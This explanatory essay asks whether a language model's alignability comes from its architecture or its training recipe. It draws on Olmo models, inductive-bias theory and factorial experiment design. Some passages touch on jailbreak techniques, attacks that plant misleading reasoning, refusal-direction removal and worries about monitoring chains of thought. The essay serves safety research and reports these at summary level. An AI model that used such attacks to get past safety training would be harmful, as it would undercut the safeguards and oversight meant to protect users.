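# Whether alignability depends on a model's architecture or on how it is trained

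## What counts as architecture, training recipe and alignability

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Some systems are easier to align than others, often for unclear reasons. Suppose two companies release chatbots of roughly equal ability. One declines dangerous requests and tells its user when a task has failed fairly consistently, while the other does so only some of the time. An engineer who knows both products points out that the less reliable one runs on a newer kind of network, and blames the network for the difference.

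The engineer could be right, but the two companies also used different text, did different amounts of safety training and rewarded different behavior, and any of these could cause the same gap. Disputes like this also arise over real models. Kahn (2026), in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, described safety experts who feared that a design choice inside OpenAI's Astra would make it harder for people to monitor the reasoning of AI agents. The cause matters because a developer can keep the network and fix the training if the training is at fault, but better safety training may only partly help if the problem is the network, and a developer should then think hard before adopting the design.

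A network's architecture is its fixed structure, meaning which computations it performs, in what order, and how information moves between layers and between positions in a text. The training recipe is everything that sets the weights, the adjustable numbers inside that structure. It includes the objective, the data, the optimizer settings and post-training.

### From an empty network to a chatbot

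Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a convenient example because Ai2 published every stage of its construction. The engineers choose the architecture first. The smaller Olmo 3 is a stack of 32 layers with about seven billion weights. These weights start as random numbers, so the model produces gibberish at first.

In pretraining, which comes next, the model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more probable. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way, followed by 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then, for the smaller model, 50 billion more to prepare it for long documents. The result is a base model,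 which continues text fluently but is not yet a dependable assistant. The team deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning in the middle stage to prepare for later training, so even the base model has had some training on this kind of material.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Ai2 applied three methods in sequence: fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards answers that pass a check. From the same base, Ettinger and colleagues made one variant that writes out long reasoning before answering, another that answers directly, and a research variant that skipped the first two methods. At a given size, all three share an architecture and a pretraining run, so any consistent difference in their behavior comes from post-training.

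Deployment comes last, when a company wraps the model in a product with standing instructions, tools and perhaps a monitor that flags unsafe inputs and outputs. None of this changes the weights, so it belongs to neither the architecture nor the recipe. When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini credit the safety of language agents to their "architecture" in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, they mean the surrounding program, which repeatedly calls a language model and stores the agent's goals in readable text. A developer could replace the network inside that program with a different kind without changing what they call the architecture.

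### Transformers, state-space models and their relatives

Most current language models are transformers, a design that goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central operation, attention, moves information between positions. At every position $i$ the network computes a key $k_i$, which works as a label, and a value $v_i$, which holds content. The current position $t$ also has a query $q_t$, which the network compares with every key so far:

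$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} w_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad w_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t^{\top} k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(q_t^{\top} k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

The output $o_t$ is a weighted sum of the values at all positions up to and including $t$. The weights $w_{t,i}$ add up to one, and a position gets a large weight when its key matches the query. Dividing by the square root of $d$, the length of the key vectors, keeps the scores in a range where training works. The model keeps every earlier key and value, so it can draw on the third token as directly at position 30,000 as at position 4. As a result, memory grows with the length of the text, and computation grows with the square of that length.

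A state-space model (SSM) keeps no such record. It carries a state $h_t$ of fixed size and updates it at each token. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, write the update as

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input and $y_t$ the output. $A_t$ controls how much of the old state survives, $B_t$ what the current token writes into it, and $C_t$ what the layer reads out. In Mamba, the best-known family of SSMs, these quantities depend on the current token, so the network can learn to hold on to a name and let a filler word go. If $A_t$ were simply 0.9 at every step, a token fifty positions back would retain about half of one percent of its original contribution. An instruction at the top of a long conversation stays available word for word to a transformer, while an SSM has only what its state has kept of it.

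Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that after 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer uses 512 mebibytes of memory, while a layer of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that also has a fixed-size state, uses about 1.

The two designs are more similar than they look, though. Substituting the SSM update into itself repeatedly also turns $y_t$ into a weighted sum over earlier positions, where the input at position $i$ has the coefficient $C_t^{\top} A_t \cdots A_{i+1} B_i$. Dao and Gu used this to show that a large class of SSMs and certain simplified forms of attention perform the same computation. This result doesn't cover standard attention, because the simplified forms omit the exponentials and the normalization. Still, anyone who expects alignability to differ sharply between transformers and SSMs should explain which of the remaining differences would cause it.

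Four other designs come up often. A hybrid model mixes attention layers with recurrent or state-space layers. Olmo Hybrid, for instance, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. A mixture of experts contains many sub-networks and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers several times before it produces each token. A diffusion language model fills in or revises many positions of a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

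### Four measures of alignability

Alignability is how much effort it takes to make a system behave as intended, and to verify that it does, at a given level of capability. The level of capability matters because a model too weak to help with anything dangerous is trivially safe in that respect. The definition covers at least four quantities that researchers can measure separately.

One measure of alignability is how a model behaves after a given amount of safety training. A researcher could train two base models on the same ten thousand examples of good refusals, then count how many harmful requests each still fulfills. Without that training, the models would be hard to rank if both failed nearly every time. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid (7B)* warns that users can easily prompt the model into producing harmful content, as they can any base model without safety filtering.

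Another measure of alignability is how many examples, how much computation or how much lost usefulness it takes to reach a fixed target behavior. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) examines lost usefulness. It compares safety-trained models from four families with copies from which the researchers removed the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activations that tracks, and partly controls, whether it declines a request. The copies stand in for models that never had safety training, though the two are not quite equivalent. A much coarser measure is which technique would be enough to reach the target. *Automating scalable oversight or RLHF research by quickly discovering new loss functions* reproduces a scale of this kind, on which one of the easier levels is a world where diligent training on human feedback works.

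Alignability can be measured by how well a model behaves after a fixed amount of training effort, or by how much effort it needs to reach a fixed level of behavior. Both measures come from the same curve, but they can favor different models. One model may be well ahead after a thousand examples and then stall, while another improves slowly at first but is the only one to reach 99 percent.

Good behavior must also hold in situations that the safety training did not cover. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) mainly studies monitors meant to catch failures in such situations, and it explains why these failures are hard to measure. Off-the-shelf models have already been trained on vast safety datasets, so researchers have to discover kinds of failure that are new to them, and developers would then probably train those failures out of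 the next generation. This complicates comparisons of architectures, because a test that is new to one model may already be covered by the other's safety training.

The remaining quantity is monitorability, which is how well an observer can identify properties of a model's behavior, chiefly from its chain of thought. The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, and much of today's checking relies on it. The experts in Kahn's article were worried about monitorability, not about whether Astra would refuse a bad request.

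So architecture could matter a lot on one measure of alignability and hardly at all on another. For example, a looped transformer might learn to refuse harmful requests as fast as an ordinary one but do more of its computation in a form that nobody can read.

### Where the line blurs

Model size is best treated as a third factor. A larger network of the same type literally has a different structure, but size changes capability so much that it would hide the effects of other differences in most comparisons. Merrill and colleagues therefore cut their hybrid from 32 attention heads (parallel units within a layer) to 30, which left it with 7.0 billion weights, close to Olmo 3's 6.8 billion.

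Loops are harder to classify, because the loop itself is architecture but the number of loops can be part of the recipe or a setting at deployment. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice and so uses roughly as much computation as a 44-layer model without storing more weights. A researcher who compares it with a rival that stores the same number of weights gives the looped model nearly twice the computation, while matching the computation gives the rival nearly twice the weights. The number of loops can also change after training. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* mentions Huginn, an academic model that its developers trained on up to 32 loops and then ran with 64.

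Diffusion language models combine architecture and training recipe in a different way. Filling in gaps is a training objective that a developer can apply to ordinary transformer layers, so it looks like part of the recipe. But the objective usually comes with a structural change, since each position can then draw on later positions as well as earlier ones. Even Olmo Hybrid has a component that involves both recipe and architecture. Merrill and colleagues changed the model's architecture partway through training by removing its explicit position encoding, the mechanism that marks where each token stands in the text.

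Developers can also change a model's architecture after most of its training. *Priming* (2026) converts a trained transformer into a hybrid by starting the new state-space layers from the old attention weights and then training only those layers to match the original's outputs. (The paper calls this stage "alignment", in a sense unrelated to safety.) The hybrid keeps much of what the original learned, so if it behaves as well as the original, that is little evidence of how a hybrid trained from scratch would behave.

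### The three positions

James Betker, then at OpenAI, argued forcefully that the training recipe matters more than the architecture. In *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, Betker (2023) wrote that a year of training generative models had shown him how closely they approximate their data. Large image generators with quite different networks ended up producing the same images. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Betker concludes that the dataset determines a model's behavior and the architecture does not. Some safety arguments also emphasize training. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* expresses hope about models trained purely by language modeling and concern about those that gain their capabilities through reinforcement learning, although the network could be identical in both.

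Betker limits his claim, though, to models with enough weights and training time. He treats everything apart from the data as a means of delivering computation efficiently. That efficiency matters when alignability is measured by the amount of safety training required, because two architectures that eventually converge could still need very different amounts to get there.

The case for architecture is that no developer trains forever, and the way information moves through a network affects what it learns early, what it learns only with difficulty and how much of its working an observer can see. Merrill and colleagues found that Olmo Hybrid reached the same score as Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 percent fewer training tokens. Ai2's model card also lists changes to the data mix and the learning-rate schedule, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference. Still,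 the result makes it hard to assume that the effects of architecture have disappeared by the time real training stops. But MMLU measures capability, so this result doesn't show that the same holds for safety training.

The remaining view is that the question has no single answer, because the effect of a training recipe depends on the architecture it is applied to. This is plausible on general grounds. *Language models are not inherently safe* argues that the danger lies in the computation a model ends up performing, and that architecture and training matter only by making dangerous computations more or less likely. If both act through the same trained weights, there is no particular reason to expect their effects to be independent.

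Olmo Hybrid offers a possible example, again from capability. Merrill and colleagues suspected that removing the position encoding would suit a hybrid especially well, because its recurrent layers already track order. On a test with 64,000-token inputs, the hybrid scored 76.9 with the older method and 85.0 with the encoding removed. Olmo 3 scored 70.9 with the older method, but the comparison has no score for it with the encoding removed, so we can't tell whether the change favors hybrids or helps every model equally. If some safety training methods similarly favor one architecture, the engineer's claim about the two chatbots could be true under one company's recipe and false under the other's.

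## What theory predicts before any measurement

### Why the recipe might decide everything

Betker gives no measurements for the claim that the dataset determines behavior, but a simple mathematical argument supports it. Pretraining reduces the average loss, which is high when the token that actually comes next had a low probability. If $p_\theta$ stands for the probabilities that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token, and $p$ for the true probabilities in the text, the loss splits into two parts:

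$$L(\theta) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

$H(p)$ is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can reduce. The other term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when they match. So if a transformer and an SSM are both flexible enough to reach the minimum, they must give the same probability to every continuation of every text that the data can contain. For example, if one refuses a certain kind of request 97 percent of the time, the other must too.

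Betker saw that models that generate an image piece by piece ended up producing the same pictures as diffusion models. The models also picked up incidental regularities, such as which photos people tend to take. By the same logic, a chatbot should pick up the habits of whoever wrote its example answers, whatever its architecture.

The argument also applies to fine-tuning on example answers, which normally uses the same loss. It is weaker for reinforcement learning. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer passes a check, many different chains of thought can get full reward, so there is no longer a single optimal model. A penalty for drifting from the starting model narrows the range of optimal models, but not every training recipe includes one.

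### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from networks' outputs to their internal representations. It proposes that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different media, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It suggests three mechanisms. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on many tasks narrows the options. Larger networks can express more functions, so the best one is more likely to be among them. Deep networks also tend toward simple fits, which would keep large networks from settling on needlessly complicated and idiosyncratic ones.

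Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and data. The models that did well on more tasks also represented images more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found its nearest neighbors according to a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbors according to a language model, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the score only reached 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement. They leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference. They also acknowledge that researchers' shared preferences and hardware may have made models more alike.

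Later work has weakened the hypothesis. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that in a collection of 1,024 image-caption pairs, an item can have the same nearest neighbor in two models because the collection contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs, the overlap in neighbors between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Stronger language models had also tended to overlap more with vision models, but this trend leveled off among recent language models.

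Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that wider and deeper networks get higher similarity scores by chance alone. They estimated the chance level by shuffling which image went with which caption. Correcting for it lowered the correlation between language ability and one common measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85, so they conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together but not on the larger geometry. Koepke and colleagues doubt even the convergence on close inputs, because neighbors in a collection this small reflect only broad categories.

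We can't infer much from this about two language models with different architectures, since both learn from text. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between models of the same medium held up as the collection grew, and researchers can compare transformers with SSMs directly. Matching representations also don't guarantee matching behavior. Two chatbots could both represent a dangerous request as similar to other dangerous requests and still differ in whether they answer it.

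### Why the data might leave behavior open

The argument from loss covers only the kinds of text that the training data contain, and a deployed model meets others. Any finite set of examples is compatible with many functions that disagree elsewhere, a problem known as underdetermination. A learning system's tendency to arrive at some of these functions rather than others is its inductive bias. Bayes' rule gives a compact way to write this:

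$$P(f \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid f)\, P(f)$$

Here $f$ is a complete rule from inputs to outputs, and $P(\text{data} \mid f)$ measures how well it fits the training examples. $P(f)$ is its probability before any training, which for a neural network is the chance that the architecture computes $f$ when its weights are random. If two functions fit the data equally well, any difference in their probability after training comes from $P(f)$, which the architecture helps determine.

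Suppose a company trains a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. In its training examples, every harmful request happens to contain an alarming word such as "bomb" or "poison", and no harmless request does. Two rules then fit the examples perfectly: refuse harmful requests, or refuse requests that contain an alarming word. The rules give different results when a user asks how to get into an ex-partner's email account, a harmful request with no alarming word.

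Suppose that before training, architecture A makes the word rule four times as probable as the harm rule, and architecture B does the reverse. If these are the only two candidates, A has a 20 percent chance of learning the harm rule and B has an 80 percent chance. B is therefore much more likely to be safe, even though the recipe and the training score are identical. Another million examples of the same sort would not help A, because both rules fit them all.

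What would help is a harmful request without an alarming word, labeled "refuse". Labels are sometimes wrong, so suppose that each such example is ten times as probable under the harm rule as under the word rule. After $n$ of them, the odds are

$$\frac{P(f_{\text{harm}} \mid \text{data})}{P(f_{\text{word}} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(f_{\text{harm}})}{P(f_{\text{word}})} \times 10^{n}$$

| Separating examples | A learns the harm rule | B learns the harm rule |
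|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 71% | 98% |
| 2 | 96% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 99.98% |

The architectures' starting odds differ by a factor of 16, and each example changes the odds by a factor of 10, so A needs only about 1.2 more examples than B to reach the same point. In this model, a difference in inductive bias changes how much safety data an architecture needs. That change could be trivial or enormous. If the starting odds differed by a factor of $10^{100}$, A would need a hundred extra examples of exactly the right kind, and someone would have to think of collecting them.

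The first example also raises A's chance by 51 percentage points and B's by only 18, although it carries the same weight of evidence for both. A recipe can therefore look better suited to one architecture just because that architecture had more room to improve.

### Do real networks follow the formula?

Developers train networks by gradient descent rather than by drawing random weights until a network fits the data, and gradient descent could have a bias of its own. To find out how much this matters, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained between ten thousand and a million copies of small networks from different random starts. In one experiment, each copy learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even until it got all 10,000 training images right, and the researchers then recorded how it labeled 100 new ones. About $10^{30}$ labelings of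 those 100 images are compatible with a perfect training score, but a few tens of them accounted for 90 percent of the runs.

Mingard and colleagues also estimated how often random weights that fit the training images would produce each labeling, using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. For the common labelings, the two probabilities were typically within a factor of ten of each other. They also found strong correlations for convolutional networks and a reasonable correlation for a recurrent network that classified movie reviews. They conclude that most of the inductive bias is already present in the untrained network and that the optimizer has only a secondary effect.

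This is good evidence that the formula describes small networks, but weaker evidence that architecture matters more than training. Adding max-pooling, an operation designed to improve image networks, reduced the average error on clothing pictures from 2.25 to 1.96 percent. In the digit network, increasing the batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update) from 32 to 512 raised the error from 1.13 to 2.67 percent. The datasets differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but changing an ordinary training setting had at least as visible an effect as changing the architecture.

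The agreement also weakened when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20 percent of the training labels. The labelings that both methods found then made up 99.3 percent of the probability in the random-weight estimate but only 24.3 percent of what the trained networks produced. Internet text contains many errors and contradictions, so the optimizer may matter more for language models than the experiments with clean labels imply.

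In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined $P(f)$ directly by measuring the complexity of the functions that various networks compute when their weights are random. One measure was how well the outputs compress. Networks with ReLU activations, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, almost always computed simple functions. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalization, which rescales internal values, also favored simplicity. Multiplying internal values together, as attention does, favored complexity. In an untrained GPT-2, a transformer language model, swapping the activation function changed how repetitive the generated sequences were, much as it had in the simpler networks.

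These biases survived training. On the harder versions of a modular arithmetic task, a ReLU network could learn the training examples perfectly and still fail on new ones, while some networks with other activation functions solved them. Another task, which closely resembles the chatbot with the alarming words, used pictures of a digit beside a colored band, where either the digit or the color was enough to predict the answer. Networks biased toward simplicity relied on the color, and those tuned to an intermediate level of complexity did best on the digit. Here too, training pictures in which the color was uninformative would have counted against the color rule in every network.

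### Equal loss can hide different behavior

The argument for the recipe assumes that models reach the minimum of the loss, but real models only approach it. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, show that getting closer to the minimum does not always make models more alike. They compared transformers that had the same architecture and recipe and differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Between training steps 256 and 2,000, the loss kept falling while the models' predictions grew less alike. After that, the larger models' predictions slowly became more alike again, but those of the smallest models, with 14 million weights, ended up about as far apart as they had started.

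This partly supports Betker, who had claimed convergence only for models with enough weights. But the result is an average, and on rare tokens the models disagreed more at the end of training than at the start. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found a similar pattern in models' internal representations, which agree less for rare words than for common ones. Their results suggest that the noise in a word's representation scales with the inverse square root of the word's frequency, so a word a hundred times rarer would have about ten times the noise.

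Safety often depends on rare situations. Suppose that at one token in 100,000, a model starts either to refuse a dangerous request or to comply with it, and that the training data contain a refusal 99 percent of the time. A model that refuses only half the time has about 0.92 bits of extra loss at that token. Averaged over all tokens, this is less than 0.00001 bits, too little to notice on a training curve. Safety training reduces the problem by making such tokens common in the data, but only for the kinds of request that its designers included.

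Even a direct comparison of two models' outputs on ordinary text can miss important differences. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated the divergence between many pairs of models on 10,000 text samples. Models that differed only in their seed were about 0.1 bits per byte apart. Fine-tuning moved a model by a median of 0.40, and storing its weights in 8-bit precision moved it by 0.44. Developers fine-tune a model to change its behavior, but they reduce precision to save memory and hope the behavior stays the same, so the size of the divergence is a poor guide to its importance. Random pairs drawn from all model types were 2.2 apart, but those types can differ in data as well as architecture.

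### A difference in bias can be too small to matter

The case for architecture depends on how much a function's probability changes from one architecture to another. Mingard and colleagues found that the probabilities of different functions can vary by hundreds of orders of magnitude within one architecture, but this doesn't show that they differ much between architectures. If a transformer and an SSM both favor the harm rule by a factor of a billion, the choice between them hardly matters, even though both have a very strong inductive bias.

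There is some reason to expect transformers and SSM language models to learn similar representations. Huh and colleagues expect networks to converge because they share a bias toward simple functions, and Teney and colleagues traced that bias to particular components. Transformers and most SSM language models both have residual connections and normalization layers. Mamba's token-dependent updates also multiply internal values together, as attention does. Teney and colleagues got their largest contrasts from activations such as sine waves, which are rarely used in language models. Their experiments therefore show that architecture can change what a network learns, but not that the options developers choose between differ by much.

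More training data also reduces the differences that do exist. When Mingard and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images, the probability concentrated on fewer labelings. But more data helps only if some of the examples separate the competing rules, as the case of the alarming words shows. Large datasets contain many such examples by accident, but it is much less certain that they contain the right ones for a deliberately disguised request.

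### What each argument predicts

If alignability depends mainly on training, replacing a transformer with a state-space model or a hybrid while keeping the data and objective should change refusal rates and honesty about as much as changing the random seed does. Any larger gap should shrink as the models grow and train for longer. Changing the data while keeping the architecture should have much bigger effects. These may extend well beyond the subject of the new data, as in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave worse more broadly.

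If inductive bias matters, two architectures with the same safety training should still behave alike on requests similar to the training examples, so agreement there wouldn't favor either argument. They should differ in cases that the examples leave open, such as an unfamiliar language or a harmful request in innocent wording. These differences should persist if a developer adds more examples of the same kind, but disappear if the new examples distinguish between the competing rules.

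A gap that remains even with more training data would suggest that the architecture cannot produce the desired behavior. For example, an SSM cannot follow an instruction from early in a conversation if its fixed-size state no longer contains that instruction, however many examples of instruction-following it was trained on. In the formula, $P(f)$ is zero for the desired behavior, and more data cannot raise it.

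Both arguments largely do not apply to monitorability, because they concern which function a network computes, not how it computes it. Koepke and colleagues cite earlier findings that models can agree in function while their internal representations differ.

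## Designing a comparison that separates architecture from recipe

Testing these predictions requires pairs of systems that differ in architecture but not in recipe, or the reverse. Companies rarely release such pairs, so researchers usually have to train their own. A comparison can go wrong well before training starts.

### What to measure and what to match

Researchers should choose the measure before they see any results. Alignability covers at least four quantities, and someone who chooses afterward can probably find one that favors either network. The measure should also be more specific than "safety", such as the share of 500 harmful requests that a model fulfills after fine-tuning on 10,000 example refusals. The test should include harmless requests too, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

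The researcher next lists everything that differs between the two systems. For two companies' chatbots, the list would include the number of weights, the way each model cuts text into tokens, the pretraining data, the optimizer settings, the post-training examples and rewards, and the standing instructions and sampling settings during the test. The researcher can hold each factor equal, vary it on purpose, or leave it uncontrolled and say so in the report. The most dangerous factor is one missing from the list, because its effect will look like an effect of the architecture.

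A comparison of two architectures cannot hold everything equal. Olmo Hybrid learned more per token than Olmo 3, so two such models can match in training tokens or in capability, but not both. Matching tokens shows what each architecture learns from the same data, while matching computation shows what a developer gets for a fixed computing budget. Matching loss gives two models that predict text equally well on average, although they may still behave differently on rare tokens. Matching capability fits the definition of alignability best.

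If one architecture learns faster, though, matching capability requires the researcher to stop its training early or make the other model larger, and either step introduces a new difference. Matching also hides any effect architecture has on safety through capability. Suppose hybrids are less safe only because they are better at following instructions, including harmful ones. A comparison at equal capability would correctly find no difference, but a developer who replaced a transformer with a hybrid and kept the same data would still get a less safe model.

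### Tuning and repetition

Developers have spent years finding training settings that suit transformers. If a researcher reuses those settings for an SSM, a poor result may be due more to the learning rate than to the architecture. It is fairer to tune each architecture equally, for instance with twenty trial runs over the same range of learning rates, and to pick each one's best run by the same rule. That rule must not use the requests in the final test, or luck on those requests will partly determine which model wins.

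After this tuning, the two networks may have different learning rates, so their recipes may not be strictly identical. Testing them with identical settings is still worthwhile, but it only shows what would happen if a company put a new network into its existing pipeline and changed nothing else.

Each combination also needs several runs with different random seeds. If harmful compliance varies by four points from seed to seed, a three-point gap between one transformer and one SSM is little evidence that the architectures differ. Three fine-tuning runs from a single pretrained model don't show how much the result would change with a second pretraining run, but pretraining is often too expensive to repeat.

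### Crossing architectures with recipes

A matched pair shows the effect of architecture under one recipe. A researcher can test whether that effect holds under other recipes by training every architecture with every recipe, which is called a factorial design.

| Harmful requests fulfilled (invented) | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 40% | 8% | 24% |
| SSM | 44% | 10% | 27% |
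| Average | 42% | 9% | |

The recipe effect is the difference between the column averages, 42 − 9 = 33 points. The architecture effect is the difference between the row averages, 27 − 24 = 3 points. Recipe 2 lowers harmful compliance by 32 points in the transformer and by 34 in the SSM, so the interaction is 2 points.

Suppose the more reliable chatbot is the transformer trained with recipe 2 and the less reliable one is the SSM trained with recipe 1. The engineer compares 8 percent with 44 percent and attributes the 36-point gap to the new network. Retraining the SSM with recipe 2 would remove 34 of those points.

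The interaction is harder to interpret than the two main effects because it depends on the scale. The SSM gains slightly more from recipe 2 in percentage points, but the transformer gains more proportionally, since its rate falls by a factor of 5 compared with 4.4 for the SSM. A claim that a safety method "works better" on one architecture should therefore specify the scale, especially if the architectures started from different levels.

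Small effects are also hard to detect. If each of the four models faced its own random sample of 500 requests, the standard error would be about 1.8 points for the architecture effect and 3.6 points for the interaction. The architecture effect would then be doubtful, and the interaction would be indistinguishable from zero. Reducing the interaction's standard error to one point would take about 6,500 requests per model, and even this ignores the variation between seeds. (Giving all four models the same requests would probably help somewhat.)

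Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, built a 2×2 design from real language models to study cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent mortality rate. The two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, had changed in opposite directions on some biases when their developers trained them to follow instructions. On one test of whether prior beliefs interfere with judging an argument's logic, T5's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50, on a scale from −1 to 1, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32.

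Itzhak and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds per combination, and measured 32 biases. Models that shared a pretrained starting point had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data.

This doesn't establish that architecture matters, because T5 and OLMo learned from different pretraining text and also differ in architecture (T5 reads its input with a separate encoder, and OLMo does not). A factorial design can separate only the factors it crosses, and Itzhak and colleagues crossed the instruction data with the whole pretrained model, which combines the architecture with most of the recipe. Pretraining data seems the likelier explanation, since they found supporting results with Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, two transformers of very similar design.

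### Why the answer depends on the range of recipes

In the first invented table, harmful compliance seems to depend almost entirely on the recipe. Now suppose another team tests a transformer and an SSM with two similar, fairly good recipes. These numbers are invented too.

| Harmful requests fulfilled (invented) | Recipe 3 | Recipe 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9% | 8% | 8.5% |
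| SSM | 16% | 14% | 15% |
| Average | 12.5% | 11% | |

Architecture now accounts for 6.5 points and the recipe for 1.5. The reversal looks even larger in an analysis of variance, the standard statistical method for dividing variation among causes, because it squares the effects. The recipe would account for 99 percent of the variation in the first table, and architecture would account for 94 percent in the second.

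Part of the change is a larger gap between the architectures, which would be a real interaction if it replicated. But the recipe effect shrank because the second team chose two recipes that hardly differ. Even if the architecture gap had stayed at 3 points, it would have been twice the recipe effect. The share of alignability due to architecture is therefore undefined until someone specifies which architectures and recipes are being compared.

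Geneticists had a similar argument about genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), first published in 1974, the biologist Richard Lewontin objected to dividing human traits into a genetic share and an environmental share. He called the analysis of variance a "local analysis" because its result depends on which genotypes and environments the population contains. A trait can be completely heritable in one population and still change completely after a simple change in the environment.

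Lewontin also doubted that it always makes sense to divide credit between causes. If two workers both lay bricks for a wall, we can count each one's bricks, but if one lays the bricks and the other only mixes the mortar, we can't determine who contributed more by comparing the volumes of brick and mortar. A trained model is more like the second case, because its recipe can only have an effect through some architecture.

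Lewontin's alternative was the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. The equivalent for AI would show how each architecture behaves under each recipe, and the two invented tables would be small pieces of it. If the gap between two architectures is the same under every recipe, measuring it once is enough. Lewontin complained that geneticists often assumed the equivalent for genotypes without evidence, and fruit-fly data he reproduced show many genotypes changing rank as the temperature changes.

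He also pointed out that nobody can measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, because that would require raising people with the same genotype in many environments. But AI researchers can train one architecture under as many recipes as their compute allows.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticized Lewontin's examples for not clearly distinguishing effects from measurable factors. The distinction also matters for AI, because a recipe effect of 33 points doesn't show which ingredient is responsible. Recipe 2 might have better refusals, more of them, or just a lower learning rate, and finding out takes further experiments that change one ingredient at a time.

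### What a ranking of released models can show

Much of the evidence on language-model safety comes from released models, which were not built for a controlled comparison. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families. It used five sets of test requests, 56 jailbreak techniques (ways of wording a request to get past safety training) and attacks that imitate the opening of a model's reasoning. The three safest models were GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which are mixtures of experts.

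All three models are mixtures of experts, but they also learned to reason at length before answering, and they come from only two developers, OpenAI and Alibaba. Their safety could therefore come from the architecture, the reasoning training, the amount of safety work the two companies did, or some combination of these. However, Ministral-3-14B and the 12- and 27-billion-weight versions of Gemma 3, which are not mixtures of experts, were safer than several much larger models that are, including Qwen3-235B-A22B. Li and colleagues note that the companies' safety data and methods are not comparable, and leave the effect of mixtures of experts open.

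Li and colleagues are less careful about reasoning. They present the top three models as evidence that reasoning improves safety, although the ranking confounds reasoning with the same other factors. Their comparison of models that can answer with or without reasoning is better evidence, because the weights stay the same, and it shows the opposite pattern. Across four such models, 16.3 percent of responses to the SorryBench requests were unsafe with reasoning and 9.3 percent without, before any attack on the reasoning was added.

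Even this comparison depends on the measure. A response counted as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer contained harmful content. When only final answers were counted, the unsafe rate with reasoning was 10.8 percent, so most of the gap comes from counting the reasoning text. When an attacker supplied the opening words of the response, reasoning had the opposite effect, at least for GPT-OSS-120B. On the AdvBench requests, none of its responses were unsafe with reasoning, compared with 35.2 percent without.

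The strongest evidence about recipes in this work comes from distillation, where a developer trains one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek trained several existing models on reasoning text from its R1 model without changing their architectures. Li and colleagues found these distilled versions were generally less safe than the original models. In the most extreme case, they appended misleading reasoning to harmful requests from AdvBench, and the attack succeeded on 7.9 percent of requests against the original Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 58.6 percent against the distilled version.

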